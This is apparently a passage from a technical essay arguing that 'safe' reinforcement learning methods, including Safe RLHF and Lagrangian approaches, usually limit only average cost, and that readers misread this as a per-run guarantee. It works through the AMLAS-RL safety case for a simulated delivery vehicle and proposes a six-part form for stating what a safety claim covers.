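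*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) comes closest to the misreading described in the complaint. It credits Safe RLHF with "a stronger safety guarantee" than training that only steers a model away from low rewards. It also recommends safe reinforcement learning for language models in which "even infrequent dangerous outputs are unacceptable", but a constraint on the average permits such outputs. The comparison with ordinary training may still be fair, since Safe RLHF did reduce harmful responses more in tests.

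Researchers who build on a method usually find the average in its equations, because they need the equations for their own work. A plant manager or an official who reads only a summary has no such reason to look, but the claim that these readers miss the difference is untested.

### In defence of the broad label

The strongest argument that the label does not mislead is that "safe" names a research field, which has had a broad definition since 2015. García and Fernández included methods that only aim at reasonable performance where safety matters, so a paper that constrains an average uses the word as its intended readers do. Authors also tend to state what they limit. Dai and colleagues show the limit they would have preferred next to the average they used. Vignola and colleagues say in their conclusion that they use the classical expected-cost formulation and leave limits on individual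 states to future work.

An average is also the right measure for some harms that accumulate. Suppose each hard stop adds one unit of wear to the warehouse robot's brakes, and a run adds 25 units on average with a standard deviation of 50. Single runs vary widely, but over 10,000 independent runs the total is about 250,000 units, with a standard deviation of 2% of that total. A maintenance planner needs the average and has little use for the probability of a bad run. The same applies to energy use and to a worker's exposure to noise over a year.

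In all these cases, the harm adds up in one place. If a cargo spoils after too much exposure on a single trip, a low average over all trips doesn't save it, because one crate's unused allowance can't protect another. Two policies with the same expected cost can wear out the brakes at the same rate and still differ greatly in how often they endanger someone.

Stronger guarantees are also harder to obtain because they usually require a model of the system, and nobody has a reliable model of which sentences will harm which readers. Peng and colleagues call the search for a language model that meets the limit on every response "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". A model that refused every request would come close to meeting it, but would be useless. If researchers had to prove a limit on every response before calling a method safe, they could not have used the word for one that cut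 harmful responses from 53% to 2.45% in its own tests, which is a worthwhile reduction.

### The case for a narrower word

This defence works for people who read the definition, but a method's name also appears without it in software libraries, grant reports and product descriptions. The people who see the name there are the least able to check what it means, and some of them will work next to a machine that uses the method. Authors could easily use an accurate name. "Cost-constrained reinforcement learning" describes Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian methods well, and "constrained" is already in common use.

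A less drastic proposal is to leave "safe" alone and reserve "provably safe" for methods with a stated probability or a hard limit. Krasowski and colleagues already use "provably safe" for hard guarantees. This would help, but a method could easily meet the rule without giving the assurance that readers expect. Vignola and colleagues' method could qualify, for example, because their theorem states a probability, but the theorem limits only average cost. "Certifiable" has the same weakness, since a certificate can be about an average, and "hard" has conflicting meanings in the literature.

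The narrower term would exclude the weakest claims, but readers would still have to check what each paper proves and for which system, because even a proof of a hard limit covers only the modelled system.

### Where the wrong reading does damage

When the label misleads, it first affects comparisons between methods. Suppose a benchmark ranks policies by reward, provided that they average fewer than 25 violations per run. A policy that earns a reward of 95 with 24 violations per run would rank above a filtered policy that earns 80 with none. The filter lowers reward by preventing violations that the benchmark permits. The ranking is correct for the benchmark's problem, but it does not help a buyer who needs to prevent violations.

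The choice of measure can change which method appears safer, even among methods that solve the same problem. Peng and colleagues also tested SACPO, another language-model method with an average constraint. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 90.58% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe and 80.72% of SACPO's. GPT-4's ratings reversed the order, with 51.16% for Safe RLHF and 59.50% for SACPO.

The danger is greater when a single violation is fatal. Suppose a collision kills someone, adds 1 to the cost and ends the run, so the average cost per run can't exceed 1. A cost limit of 25 copied from a benchmark would then allow every policy, including one that kills someone in every run.

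To keep the risk at one death in a million runs, the designer would need a budget of 0.000001, and an algorithm that estimates cost from small batches of runs could not enforce it. Even if the true risk were a hundred times too high, only about 0.5% of 50-run batches would contain a death. In the rest, the algorithm would measure a cost of zero and treat the policy as safe. An expected-cost constraint can express the right limit here, but trial-and-error training can't show that the policy meets it.

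The last part of the complaint, that people approve systems on a wrong basis, is a conjecture. An accident report could establish it, as could an approval in which someone treated an average as a guarantee about each run. The race car and the language models above are research tests, so they don't establish it. A worked example of a safety case shows how the mistake could happen.

### From a cost curve to a safety case

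A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building one. AMLAS-RL adapts an earlier procedure for supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples.

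AMLAS-RL has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, planning the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the team writes part of the argument and attaches the evidence for it. If a requirement is not met, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

A training curve that falls below a budget would be only a small part of this evidence. The team also has to describe where the system will operate and base its limits on a study of hazards. If it trains in a simulator, it must show that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics, covers the conditions of use and supplies the same kind of sensor data. A separate group writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so they can't train the system to pass. During deployment, a log records the sequence of events before each failure.

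Imrie and colleagues apply the procedure to a simulated delivery vehicle with enough energy for 250 time steps. It must reach its goal before the energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, and it may collide with an obstacle in at most 10%. It must also not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, because the hazard study found that a cumulative exposure of about that length could put the cargo at substantial risk. The developers trained the vehicle with penalties for unsafe zones and collisions. They then ran 1,000 trials, and the verifiers ran their own:

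| Requirement | Developers' trials | Verifiers' random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | Mean 15.94 | Mean 15.51 | Mean 23.48 | Mean 17.52 |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

For the model checking, the verifiers built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials and calculated the results from it.

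The targeted trials justified the separate verification plan by revealing a problem that the random trials had not. When the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it failed to meet two of its three requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise the team to return to the planning stage. A developer who relied on an average over random starting positions could have sent the vehicle to a site where it often starts beside an obstacle.

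The requirement on unsafe zones, however, applies to each mission, while every test of it uses a mean. A mean of 15.94 time steps over 1,000 trials is 15,940 steps in total. As many as 759 trials could have broken the limit of 20, with 21 steps each, or none could have. The developers could have counted the trials above 20 from the data they already had.

Missions plausibly differed in their exposure to unsafe zones. Successful missions lasted about 89 steps on average, while about 32% of missions ran out of energy after all 250 steps and so had much more time to enter those zones. Imrie and colleagues correctly describe the usual constraint as a limit on expected cost, so they understand the theory. However, their test plan substitutes an average for a limit on each mission by comparing average outcomes with the requirements.

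The result for reaching the goal is also weaker than it looks, because a vehicle that truly succeeded in only 58% of missions would score 60.2% or more in about 8% of such tests. The example also contains small errors. A thousand trials can't produce a collision rate of 7.56%, which would be 75.6 collisions. In the verifiers' model, the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal are swapped between the definitions and the formulas, so the formulas as printed would require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only if the software used the intended meanings. An independent reviewer should find errors like these before anyone relies on the argument.

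Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This assumption is reasonable in an illustration, but it would be one of the hardest claims to support in a real safety case. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, which would require evidence that results from the simulator carry over.

### A form for stating an assurance

Authors could prevent most of these mistakes without agreeing on a new name, by stating six things about every method they call safe:

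- **Quantity:** what the method limits, and whether the limit applies to each step, each run or an average over runs.
- **Probability:** how likely it is that the limit holds, and whether the chance lies in the run or in the learning.
- **Period:** whether the claim covers training, operation or both.
- **System:** the robot, simulator or mathematical model, and the version of the software.
- **Assumptions:** what must be true for the claim to hold.
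- **Evidence:** a proof for this version, or the number and kind of tests.

The expected-cost example below is Vignola and colleagues' race car. The filtered example is the type of shield that Heck and colleagues build from logs of earlier choices.

| | Race car with an expected-cost limit | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Average energy lost in collisions with the tyres per run, at most 15 | Whether a run ever reaches a bad state |
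| Probability | None stated for this version | Failure in at most a chosen share of runs, whatever policy the shield corrects |
| Period | 75 runs of learning on the real car, after training on 25,000 recorded steps | The whole run, in training or operation, while the shield is active |
| System | One remote-controlled car, with five neural networks as models of its motion | A finite model with known transition probabilities |
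| Assumptions | The networks' predictions cover the car's real behaviour, and training finds a policy that meets the limit in all five | The model matches the real system, the shield has the full history of the run, and at least one policy meets the limit |
| Evidence | Three repetitions of the experiment and no theorem | A proof, with experiments on example models |

Vignola and colleagues would need a separate entry for the version of their algorithm that uses Gaussian processes, giving the theorem and its probability. Putting the two entries side by side would make it clear that the theorem is not about the car.

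The shield's claim about a single run is stronger than the race car's, but it applies to a mathematical model, while the race car's results come from a physical machine. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of runs. If the permitted probability of failure is 1% per run and a shielded warehouse robot completes 100 independent runs a day, the chance of at least one failure in a day can be as high as 63%.
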